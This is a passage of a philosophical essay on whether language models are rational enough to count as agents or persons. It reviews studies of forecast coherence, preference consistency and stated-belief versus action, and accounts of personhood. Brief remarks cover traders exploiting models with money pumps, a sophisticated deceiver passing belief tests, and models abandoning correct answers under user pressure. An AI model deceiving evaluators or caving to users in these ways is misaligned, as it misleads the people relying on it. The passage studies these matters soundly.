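A model can use reasoning to make its answers consistent. Within one conversation, it can recall its price of $0.60 for A, subtract that from $1 and offer $0.40 for not-A. With a program that records its prices, it could do the same across conversations. In practice, reasoning helps but does not make models fully consistent. Tak and colleagues, cited in Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), found that models often violated the standard axioms of rational choice, though much less when they used more reasoning. Andrews also cites Chadwick and colleagues, who showed that traders could construct Dutch books and money pumps against language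 models.

People are exploitable too. In one set of experiments that Andrews discusses, GPT-3.5 chose how to divide a budget between two goods, and its choices were more consistent than those of human subjects in comparable experiments. So exploitability cannot rule out agency in models unless it also rules out human agency. But the woman with the tea would probably refuse to trade after a few rounds, while a model that meets the trader in a new conversation each time has no memory of its losses. This makes the weights easier to exploit than a single conversation, in which the model can see what it has already paid.

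### Checking forecasts against each other

An experimenter can test a model's probabilities for coherence without knowing how the events turn out. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models about real and invented future events, using a separate query for each question. They then applied ten checks to groups of related answers. The table describes four of these checks and gives hypothetical answers that would fail them.

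| Check | What coherence requires | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of P and not-P add up to 1. | 50% that a candidate wins and 60% that she does not |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, then Q is at least as likely as P. | 30% that a bridge opens by June and 20% that it opens by December |
| Conditional | The probability of P, times the probability of Q given P, is the probability of both. | 50% for P, 50% for Q given P, and 40% for both |
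| Expected evidence | The probability of P is the average of its probabilities given Q and given not-Q, weighted by how likely each is. | 50% for P, but 70% given Q and 70% given not-Q |

No model will give exactly coherent answers every time, so Paleka and colleagues measured how much a trader could be sure of winning. They imagined a market that starts with the model's probabilities as its prices and pays traders for correcting them. For the negation check, if the model gives probability *p* to an event and *q* to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

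V = −2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

If *p* and *q* add up to 1, V is zero. A model fails the check if V is at least 0.01, which is roughly the value for answers of 0.50 and 0.60. The answers of 0.60 and 0.55 in the earlier bet give a V of about 0.023. The measure is stricter about probabilities near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 miss the correct total by 0.10, just as 0.50 and 0.60 do, but they give a V of about 0.057, because calling something nearly impossible is a much stronger claim than calling it about as likely as not.

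The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. According to Andrews, even the reasoning models had substantial violations of coherence. But more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as the conditional one, while other checks gave little indication of accuracy.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the forecasts. Their program gave a model several related questions, found the trade that would exploit its answers, and adjusted the answers to remove the profit. This made the forecasts more coherent on the checks it used, but not on other checks, and it did not make them more accurate. Training a model to forecast well may work better. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that it also became more coherent on the same tests,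 although they had not trained it for coherence. We would expect this from Joyce's proof that incoherent credences are always less accurate than they could be.

### Do models have stable preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for a utility function that fitted their choices. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the model chooses the outcome with the higher number. They found that such functions fitted the choices of more capable models better, and concluded that these models were forming coherent values.

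A utility function may fit choices that an experimenter has already collected without predicting what the model will choose next. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore varied the outcomes. They took 100 statements from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, producing seven-step "ladders". In an invented example, a ladder about an endangered bird runs from a few survivors in a zoo to large flocks across its old range. A model that prefers a modest recovery of the bird to a new concert hall should also prefer a full recovery to the concert hall.

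Ajayi and colleagues compared every version with each of 30 unrelated statements 20 times, switching the order of the options in half of the trials. A model passed with a particular ladder and unrelated statement if it chose each better version at least as often as any worse one. On average, the 16 model configurations passed in 59.5% of cases. The table gives the scores for models tested both with and without reasoning.

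| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more coherent, but it made GLM-4.5 less coherent. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, since GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings. This is evidence against the claim that coherent values simply emerge as models grow.

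When Ajayi and colleagues asked models directly which of two versions on a ladder was preferable, the models gave the expected answer 97.3% of the time on average, so the failures were not due to confusion about which versions were better. Opus 4.6 gave the expected answer more than 98% of the time, but then violated its own ranking in 20–24% of the tests against unrelated statements. This is a fairly clear case of a model choosing against its stated preferences, although the choices were still only between sentences.

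Still, the pass rate makes the models look less coherent than they are, because a single small dip on a ladder counts as a failure. If the six steps between neighbouring versions failed independently, a model with the average score would get each step right about 92% of the time. An observer can also use the ladders to predict choices she has not seen. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the comparisons and tested it on the rest. Given one trial in which a language model chose the version from the ladder and one in which it did not, the statistical model assigned a higher probability of that choice to the first trial about 92% of the time. When they shuffled the order of the versions, the figure fell to 66%.

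A high pass rate can also be misleading, because a model that always chose the bird's recovery over the concert hall, however modest the recovery, would pass without responding to the differences between versions. This may partly explain Opus 4.6's high scores. Its choices changed little from one version to the next, and with reasoning on, they showed a clear upward trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any configuration. Preferring any recovery to a concert hall is not irrational, but we can learn little from such a result about how finely the model weighs outcomes.

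The models were most inconsistent about religion and personal freedom. With reasoning on, they passed 43% of the time for religion and 39% for personal freedom, compared with 89% for statements about life and species. GPT-5.4 with reasoning passed 10% of the time for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, where people argue much more about religious freedom than about whether a species should survive.

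The format of a question can also affect the preferences a model states. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the results of surveys of models' cultural values depended heavily on how the experimenter presented the questions. Experiments like those of Mazeika and colleagues make a model choose between two outcomes, so a model with no preference still has to pick one. If its choice changes with the wording or layout, the model may have no preference between the outcomes rather than inconsistent preferences.

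### What perfect consistency would prove

Andrews (August 2026 version) proposes testing models more systematically, using theorems from economics that give the exact conditions under which a set of choices could have come from a rational agent. De Finetti's theorem does this for probabilities. Applied to the bets at $0.60 and $0.55, it shows a guaranteed profit of 7.5 cents per dollar staked.

Another theorem, by Sydney Afriat, does the same for purchases. Suppose a model shops twice with $10:

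| | Price of apples | Price of bread | What it buys | What the other basket would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | $1 | $2 | 2 apples and 4 loaves | $8 |
| Second trip | $2 | $1 | 4 apples and 2 loaves | $8 |

On each trip, the model spends all its money on one basket when it could have bought the other and kept $2. No stable preference for having more rather than less would explain both purchases. The model scores 0.8 on one standard measure of consistency, where 1 is fully consistent. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in the budget experiments, although Andrews points out that a test with only two goods and a few budgets is rather easy to pass.

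Andrews's last test combines beliefs and desires. A model divides its money among securities that pay out in different circumstances, such as rain or sunshine, and the test checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money could explain all its purchases. As far as he could find, nobody had run such a test on language models, and he reports no experiments of his own.

These theorems show that a model passes the test if and only if an agent that is rational in the relevant sense could have made its choices. If it passes, no further test of that kind of rationality on the same choices would reveal a problem. The experimenter doesn't need to know the right answers or decide in advance what the model ought to want.

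But passing would not show that the model has beliefs and desires. A spreadsheet that calculates probabilities correctly would pass de Finetti's test, though nobody thinks it has beliefs. The probabilities and desires that explain a model's choices might also be absurd. As Andrews emphasises, a perfectly coherent model could have terrible aims. Failing would show only that the model is not ideally rational, which nobody doubted. For Cherniak's purposes, it matters less whether the model fails at all than how large the failures are and whether they prevent us from predicting what it will do.

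### Stated probabilities and diagnoses

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the connection between belief and action more directly. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked, in one conversation, how likely each patient was to have a certain condition. In another conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. They tested 16 combinations of four medical tasks and four model configurations (GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout).

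The first test was whether a model's stated probability reflected all the information it had that was relevant to its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease. It diagnoses the disease in 40 of them, of whom 18 are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 12 are ill. The stated probability is accurate on average, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But 45% of the patients it diagnoses are ill, compared with 20% of the rest, so the model must have used information in its decisions that its stated probability left out.

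All 16 combinations failed this test, though the stronger models failed by fairly small margins. Yamin and colleagues predicted who was ill from the model's stated probability, and adding its decision reduced the error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama.

They also tested the rule that, as a model's stated probability of illness rises, it should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Nine combinations clearly showed this shift. In six others, the choices were compatible with the rule, but the evidence was too weak to show a shift. Only Llama, when diagnosing feverish children, clearly broke the rule.

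The second test is more relevant to Cherniak's condition. A doctor who puts the chance of illness at "about 30%" but diagnoses patients using details she has not put into words reports her beliefs poorly, but she does not act against them. Her decisions are better informed than her statements. We would find it much harder to understand a doctor who became less likely to treat patients as she became more confident that they were ill.

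The tests do not assume that a model wants anything in particular, such as to diagnose patients correctly. This avoids a problem Herrmann and Levinstein raised, that a model may not care about the rewards an experimenter offers. It also means that passing both tests would not prove that the model believes the probabilities it states. Yamin and colleagues say that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass. They asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so their results measure how well the model's weights connect the two, not whether a model acts on a probability it has just written down.

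Yamin and colleagues also asked models for the probability that a patient was ill, first with one fact about the patient missing and then given each possible value of that fact. The first probability should equal the weighted average of the others, as in the expected evidence check. Models often broke this rule, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. Requiring coherent probabilities before ascribing any beliefs would therefore exclude models whose stated beliefs do predict their actions.

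### Tasks that take hours

A software project, unlike a diagnosis, requires hundreds of decisions, and each has to suit both the goal and what has happened so far. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how well models handle such projects by their 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, although a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

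METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model has to succeed more often. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 32%, of its 50% horizon. METR's 80% horizons are usually much shorter than that. So the failures are not spread evenly over the work, and a model that completes half of the tasks that take a person five hours will still fail some that take a person under an hour.

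Finishing long tasks is good evidence that a model meets Cherniak's condition on action. A system that acted at random would almost never finish one. To finish, a model usually has to keep track of a goal, use what it learns and change its approach when something does not work. For example, an observer who ascribes to a model the desire to make a program run, and the belief that a certain file contains the error, can predict that it will open that file.

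Success is still not a measure of rationality. A model may succeed because it remembers a similar program from its training, and a sensible person who has never written code would fail nearly every task. A model may also fail because it acts rationally on a false belief. If it believes an error is in the wrong file, spending an hour looking there is apparently appropriate.

### How often do models act against their own beliefs?

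Cherniak's negative rationality requirement says that an agent must not take too many actions that are inappropriate given its *own* beliefs and desires. Most of the evidence that people usually cite against models, such as wrong answers and failed projects, doesn't show that they fail this requirement. Neither does the first diagnostic test, in which models' decisions reflected more than they had said.

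A modest number of reversals remain. Llama's decisions about fever moved the wrong way as its stated probability rose. Models sometimes chose a better outcome less often than a worse one, even though their earlier answers had identified it as better. But a model that put the seven versions of an outcome in random order, without ties, would pass the test once in 5,040 attempts on average, and the average model passed more than half the time. The random creature below the dam did the wrong thing on three days out of four. Nothing in these results suggests that strong models do nearly that badly, except perhaps on subjects like religion, where it is doubtful that they have settled preferences.

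These studies give only a rough idea of the rate, because none of them followed a model through a long task and compared each action with what the model had just written about its beliefs and goals. Such a study would be feasible because models with tools leave a record of both. If we connected the dinner planner to a shop, for example, it might write that the guest cannot eat peanuts and then order peanut sauce for her. An experimenter could count such orders over several hundred dinners, excluding those where the model had no way of knowing the sauce contained peanuts.

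## Which standard should a criterion of personhood use?

If the dinner planner almost never ordered food that it believed would harm a guest, we would have good evidence that it was an agent, but being an agent would not make it a person. The dog who gets her owner out of his chair by scratching at the door is also an agent, but nobody holds her responsible for lying. So a criterion of personhood has to specify whether persons must be more rational than other agents or must have something else that other agents lack.

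### From agents to persons

The case for using Cherniak's minimum goes like this:

1. Every person is an agent.
2. Every agent has beliefs and desires.
3. Having beliefs and desires takes only minimal rationality.
4. So being a person takes only minimal rationality, unless personhood adds a demand of its own.

Agents have beliefs and desires by definition, but it is less clear that every person is an agent. Wilson's *Functionalism and Moral Personhood* (1984) gives the example of a dying man in a coma. We feel bound to keep our promises to him, although he does nothing that beliefs and desires would explain. Wilson also mentions infants, whose behaviour is hard to predict from beliefs and desires but whom most people would put into a lifeboat first.

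We can answer Wilson by separating rights from responsibilities. The man in the coma keeps his rights, but nobody expects him to answer for anything unless he wakes. The premise that persons are agents is plausible for those we hold accountable, but much less so for everyone we ought to protect, since we may have reasons other than agency to protect them, such as their ability to suffer.

The claim about minimal rationality goes further than Cherniak does. His conditions are only necessary, and he leaves open whether the minimal inference condition and negative rationality together cover all the logical ability a believer needs. His objections to the ideal conditions show only that believers can fall far short of them. The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that we can't demand ideal rationality of persons merely because they are agents. Anyone who wants a higher standard has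 to base it on something that sets persons apart from other agents.

### An ideal with no passing grade

Dennett bases the standard on the concept of a person, which he thinks describes an ideal. He draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who imagined rational, self-interested people choosing the basic rules of their society. Each has to reason about what the others want and believe, and Rawls argued that they would settle on certain principles of justice. Dennett compares this to predicting a chess computer's move by working out the best one. Both calculations assume ideal reasoners, so their results describe what someone *ought* to do. On this view, justice is a norm for persons just as truth is a norm for beliefs, and creatures who treat each other unjustly are to that extent not persons.

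Nobody is perfectly just or perfectly rational, so nobody fully meets the conditions, and Dennett thinks any lower threshold would be arbitrary. To blame a man for poisoning his business partner, we have to show that he knew it was wrong and did it freely. But Dennett accepts that the same evidence is also evidence that the man falls short of the ideal, and so a reason to doubt that he is a person. Dennett says nothing could settle this doubt, even about ourselves.

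This consequence follows only if every departure from the ideal counts against being a person. Cherniak rejects the same assumption about belief, and it is even less plausible about personhood. We blame the poisoner because he is a person who did what persons ought not to do. If his crime made him less of a person, it would be hardest to blame people for the worst crimes.

Young, in *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, argues that the conditions are either too broad or too narrow. If treating something as a person is enough to make it one, almost anything could qualify. Young suggests that we could restate the law of gravity by saying that two objects love each other and try to please each other by moving closer. Ascribing only the mental states we need for prediction would rule this out, but Young replies that it might also rule out human beings if we had a complete physical theory of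 them. On the other hand, if something must *really* meet the conditions to be a person, perhaps nothing qualifies.

### Can a purpose set the grade?

An ideal standard of rationality would leave no persons. If there were no standard, even the shoes that Young accuses of hiding from him in the morning would be persons. We can tell people from shoes, so the standard must lie between these extremes. For belief, Cherniak avoids both by asking how much rationality we need to assume to predict what someone will do. A similar approach might work for persons.

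The argument about belief starts from the fact that people often predict each other correctly. The closest equivalent for persons is that people hold each other responsible, and this often works. When we ask a colleague why she missed a meeting and explain the trouble it caused, she may behave differently next time. The same conversation has some effect on a four-year-old and none on an inanimate object. We could therefore adopt a vague but non-arbitrary standard, and require whatever grade of rationality someone needs for such conversations to work.

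Tying a standard to a purpose is riskier for persons than for beliefs, however. Wilson complains that on Dennett's account, a thing's status depends on what the observer wants from it. A robber who only wants to tie up his victim could then treat him as a physical object and owe him nothing. This is a harsh reading, because Dennett requires only that we *can* sometimes predict a system from its beliefs and desires. Still, Wilson is right that nobody should lose his standing because someone else finds it convenient to ignore his mind. The standard should therefore depend on what a person can respond to, whatever the observer wants.

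A standard set this way also applies only to accountability. We cannot use it to decide whom we may harm, because a baby cannot explain herself to anyone and it is still wrong to hurt her.

### Giving reasons and listening to them

Dennett argues that if someone cannot listen to reason on some matter, we cannot hold her responsible for it. The condition applies to each matter separately. A compulsive gambler, for example, may be beyond argument about betting but reasonable about his taxes.

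Being open to argument does not require longer or harder inferences than agency does. Suppose a cook is about to make satay, and someone tells him that a guest is allergic to peanuts. He only has to see that this is a reason not to serve satay, and then change the menu. This inference is no harder than seeing that one should leave a house below a breaking dam.

Accountability requires a particular kind of inference, from a reason someone offers to a decision about what to do. Cherniak thinks there is no specific inference that every believer must be able to make. On that view, an agent that drew many conclusions from what it saw and none from what anyone told it could still have beliefs and pursue its goals, but it could not be held accountable because nobody could argue with it.

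Accountability also requires more consistency than belief does. A believer may hold two contradictory beliefs for years without connecting them. An accountable person may do the same, but when someone points out the conflict, she should usually be able to resolve it by weighing the reasons on each side. A model that drops a correct answer because a user asks "Are you sure?" has changed its answer without being given a reason to. A model comes closer to the standard when it corrects a wrong answer after reading relevant information, as the models that Ma and colleagues tested did more than half the time. We should look for both the ability to resist pressure and the ability to respond to reasons, since a system that never changed its answers would have only the first.

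Young denies that accountability requires any understanding of other minds. He imagines Grundy, a creature who thinks humans are hostile machines and sets out to destroy them. Grundy has no beliefs about anyone's beliefs, but Young thinks we would still hold him accountable for killing people. He adds that the law makes employers pay for injuries they never intended, and once held horses liable for throwing their riders.

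We would stop Grundy, and we might hold him liable. But we could not get him to see what he had done wrong, because he would take our explanation for a noise made by a machine. We can have good legal reasons to hold someone liable without thinking he is open to argument. Grundy may already reason very well about machines. Making him more logical would not help, because he lacks the idea that anyone else has a mind.

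### Wanting to have different desires

Frankfurt's condition concerns second-order desires, so it too requires something other than logical skill. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. A man might want to crave heroin just to find out what the craving is like, without wanting it to make him take any. Frankfurt calls it a "second-order volition" when someone wants a certain desire to be the one that moves him to act. An addict has one if he wants his desire to stay healthy, rather than his craving, to move him. Frankfurt holds that such volitions are essential to being a person, and he calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". He counts all nonhuman animals and small children as wantons.

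A wanton can be an excellent reasoner. He might work out the cheapest and safest way to get heroin without ever asking whether he wants the craving to move him. Even an ideally rational wanton would fail Frankfurt's condition, so requiring better inference doesn't ensure that an agent meets it.

Frankfurt's criterion also does not require a person's desires to be more consistent than a wanton's. An addict who resolves every morning to stop and gives in by noon has more conflict among his desires than a contented wanton does, but only the addict qualifies as a person. He does not have to succeed in stopping. He only has to be someone for whom the freedom of his will can be a problem.

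He does need beliefs about his own desires and some idea of how to change them. Dennett thinks that people do this by persuading themselves, and he would not be impressed by a creature that could change its desires only by taking a pill, which makes no use of its rationality. Retraining by a developer is rather like a pill that someone else gives the model. A model would be more impressive if it wrote that it tends to agree with users too quickly and that it will check its answers first, and then did so. It might only be repeating what people say about themselves, so an experimenter would have to test whether such resolutions change what it does later in the conversation.

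### How well people reason

Any standard for persons also has to fit what psychologists have found about people. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reviews some of this evidence and argues that people can be systematically irrational and still have beliefs.

One example is the selection task, which Wason and Johnson-Laird studied. There are four cards, each with one half covered. The uncovered halves show:

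- a circle on the left
- no circle on the left
- a circle on the right
- no circle on the right

People are asked which cards they need to uncover to find out whether the cards follow this rule: if there is a circle on the left, there is a circle on the right. The answer is the first and the last, because only those two could break the rule. In one group of 128 university students, five answered correctly. The most common mistakes were choosing the first card alone or the first and third.

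People did far better when the rule was more realistic. Twenty-two out of 24 answered correctly when asked which envelopes to turn over to check that any sealed one had a fivepenny stamp. But showing people their mistake on the card task did not always help. Some who had chosen only the first card then uncovered the last one and found a circle. They agreed that it broke the rule, but still insisted that they had only needed to see the first.

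People also make mistakes about probability. Kahneman and Tversky gave people short personality profiles and asked how likely each person was to belong to various groups. If a profile sounded like a Republican but not like a lawyer, people rated "Republican lawyer" as more likely than "lawyer", although every Republican lawyer is a lawyer. Their explanation for this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, is that people judge how well the profile fits each stereotype and average the two. For example, someone who put "lawyer" at 10% and "Republican" at 80% would put "Republican lawyer" at 45%, but the right answer cannot be above 10%.

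Wording alone can change people's choices, an effect known as framing. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble that might save everyone or no one, and 72% preferred the certain option. A second group had the same choice described in terms of deaths, and only 22% preferred the certain option, under which 400 people would die.

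Stich thinks we can describe such people as having irrational beliefs. The subjects in the selection task understood what they had to do, and some vigorously defended the wrong answer.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen tried to show that experiments like these could never prove normal people irrational. He argued that we work out the rules of good reasoning from people's intuitions about particular cases, and that a theory of how people reason when nothing interferes would be based on the same intuitions. He concluded that the theory would contain the same rules, so any mistakes must be slips. Stich replied that people may differ in their basic reasoning abilities, as they do in their grammar, and that even a majority can be wrong. He said that in practice we defer to experts on reasoning.

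Cohen's argument would make it unfair to compare people with models, because people would set the standard and could not fail it. If we defer to experts, as Stich suggests, we can judge both by the same rules.

### If people pass, must models pass too?

Nearly all of the 128 students failed the selection task, and nobody doubts that they were persons. If we excluded models for mistakes like theirs, we would have to exclude the students as well. This parity argument correctly shows that some mistakes are not disqualifying, but it gives us no reason to think that models qualify. Avoiding mistakes isn't enough to qualify either, since a pocket calculator doesn't commit the conjunction fallacy and isn't a person.

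A defender of a higher standard can reply that people's mistakes leave most of their beliefs intact. A student who chooses the wrong cards still knows where she lives and what she is studying, and will give the same answers if someone rewords the questions. But models sometimes reverse an answer because a user rewords the question or objects.

This difference is real, but stability can itself be irrational, even though it makes someone easier to predict and so gives us a reason to ascribe beliefs to her. In an experiment by Ross, Lepper and their colleagues that Stich describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received false feedback. The experimenters then explained that they had decided the feedback in advance, and showed people the instruction sheet. The participants' beliefs stayed stable because they ignored the fact that the evidence was worthless. Those who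 had heard that they did well still rated their ability far more highly than those who had heard that they were average.

The comparison is also unequal because a person who hears the same question twice can remember her first answer, but a model in a new conversation cannot. Tversky and Kahneman's framing experiment is a better match, since each group saw only one wording, and the groups' answers differed by 50 percentage points. A fair test would give models and people the same rewordings, with enough time between questions for people to forget their earlier answers.

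Even if people turned out to be much more stable than language models, the difference would matter more for accountability than for agency. A model can have beliefs that guide it through one conversation and are gone by the next. But we hold people to promises for months or years, which only works if whoever made the promise is still there and still accepts it.

### Two recent accounts of AI personhood

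Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes three necessary conditions for personhood. The first is agency, which a system has to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals. He treats this as roughly equivalent to having coherent goals and reliably adapting its behavior to pursue them in many kinds of environment. The other conditions are self-awareness and theory of mind, the ability to ascribe mental states to others and use this in communicating with them.

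The two descriptions of agency are not really equivalent. Dennett reports that loggers in Maine find it useful to say that a young spruce "wants" to spread its limbs, but a spruce does not adapt to a wide range of environments. Robust adaptation is much more demanding. It requires more stability than Cherniak's minimum, but not ideal rationality, since a system could miss countless consequences of its beliefs and still reliably pursue the same goal. Ward notes that language models sometimes change their behaviour because of irrelevant features of a prompt, which counts against them on this condition.

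Ward's notion of self-awareness includes the ability to evaluate one's own goals and to change as a result, which is close to Frankfurt's idea. Ward knew of no work that had tested AI systems for this ability. He found the evidence on whether any system was a person inconclusive, and he left open which entity the person would be. If GPT-4 met the conditions, each running copy might be a separate person, or all the copies might be the same person.

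Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, reject the search for conditions for personhood. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers for practical reasons and can grant separately. For example, a society could let an AI system make contracts and punish it for breaking them without giving it the vote. They point out that New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, although a river cannot reason. In maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, which is useful when its owners are out of reach. They suggest something similar for an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

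On Leibo and colleagues' account, personhood in general requires no rationality, but particular roles may require a lot of it. One of their examples is an AI system, trained on a dead woman's personal data, that acts as the executor of her will. It would need to be consistent, competent with money, faithful to her values and hard to manipulate. A system that divided the estate differently whenever an heir reworded a claim would be a bad executor.

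The river and the ship can be legal persons without being rational because people speak for the river, and the ship's owners have a reason to be careful, since they may lose it. If an AI system had no owner, a court could still take its money to compensate a victim. But the threat of losing money would deter the system only if it wanted the money, believed that certain actions would cost it money, and avoided them for that reason. So if legal personhood is partly meant to influence what the system does, the system has to meet something like Cherniak's minimum.

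### Four standards and five cases

A criterion of personhood could use one of four standards. The first requires ideal rationality, and the second requires only minimal rationality. The third, "higher" standard adds openness to reasons and the ability to want different desires. The fourth uses minimal rationality to decide who qualifies as a person, and ideal rationality as a norm for criticising those who do.

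| | Ideal | Minimal | Higher | Minimal, with the ideal as a norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician who forgets to combine two results | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes, but made a mistake |
| Young child | Fails | Passes | Fails for now | Passes, with many mistakes |
| Potted ivy | May pass | Fails only if it has too few beliefs | Fails | Fails only if it has too few beliefs |
| Creature that acts at random | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
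| Model that reasons well but changes its answers with the wording | Fails | Passes if enough of its answers are stable | Depends on the subject | As for minimal, but each change is a mistake |

The ideal standard gives the worst results. It excludes the mathematician, and it might include the ivy, which has so few beliefs and desires that it could act on all of them. The minimal standard of rationality does not exclude the ivy by itself either, so we also need Cherniak's separate requirement that a believer have a critical mass of beliefs.

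The minimal standard rightly counts a child as an agent long before anyone can reason with her. Cherniak allows that a child who cannot yet talk makes inferences, because acting appropriately on her beliefs and desires counts as concluding that the action is worth doing. If meeting the minimal standard were enough for accountability, though, we could blame her as we would an adult. The higher standard avoids this, but it would be a bad test of whom to protect because it would exclude her.

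Keeping the ideal as a norm explains why a colleague can fairly tell the mathematician that she missed something. But pragmatic rationality, which requires only the useful inferences that are feasible, is a better norm than ideal rationality, since nobody ought to spend trillions of years checking her beliefs for contradictions. Ideal rationality also seems to be one of the idealisations that Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, calls irreversible, because an ideal reasoner never has to search her memory or choose what to think about, and so is no guide to doing either well.

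A criterion of personhood should therefore use the minimal standard for the rationality that persons share with other agents, and pragmatic rationality as the norm for criticising them. If the criterion is meant to decide who is accountable, it should add openness to reasons as a separate requirement. Frankfurt's condition is harder to justify for that purpose, because someone could listen to an objection and change her plans without ever wondering which desires she wants to have.

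A model's openness to reasons can vary by subject, so it might be accountable for some things and not others. Suppose its answers about allergies stayed the same when the question was reworded but changed when someone gave it new information about a guest. We could then reasonably ask it to justify a menu. But if it made mistakes whenever a sentence contained three negations, we should not hold it to a contract full of such sentences.
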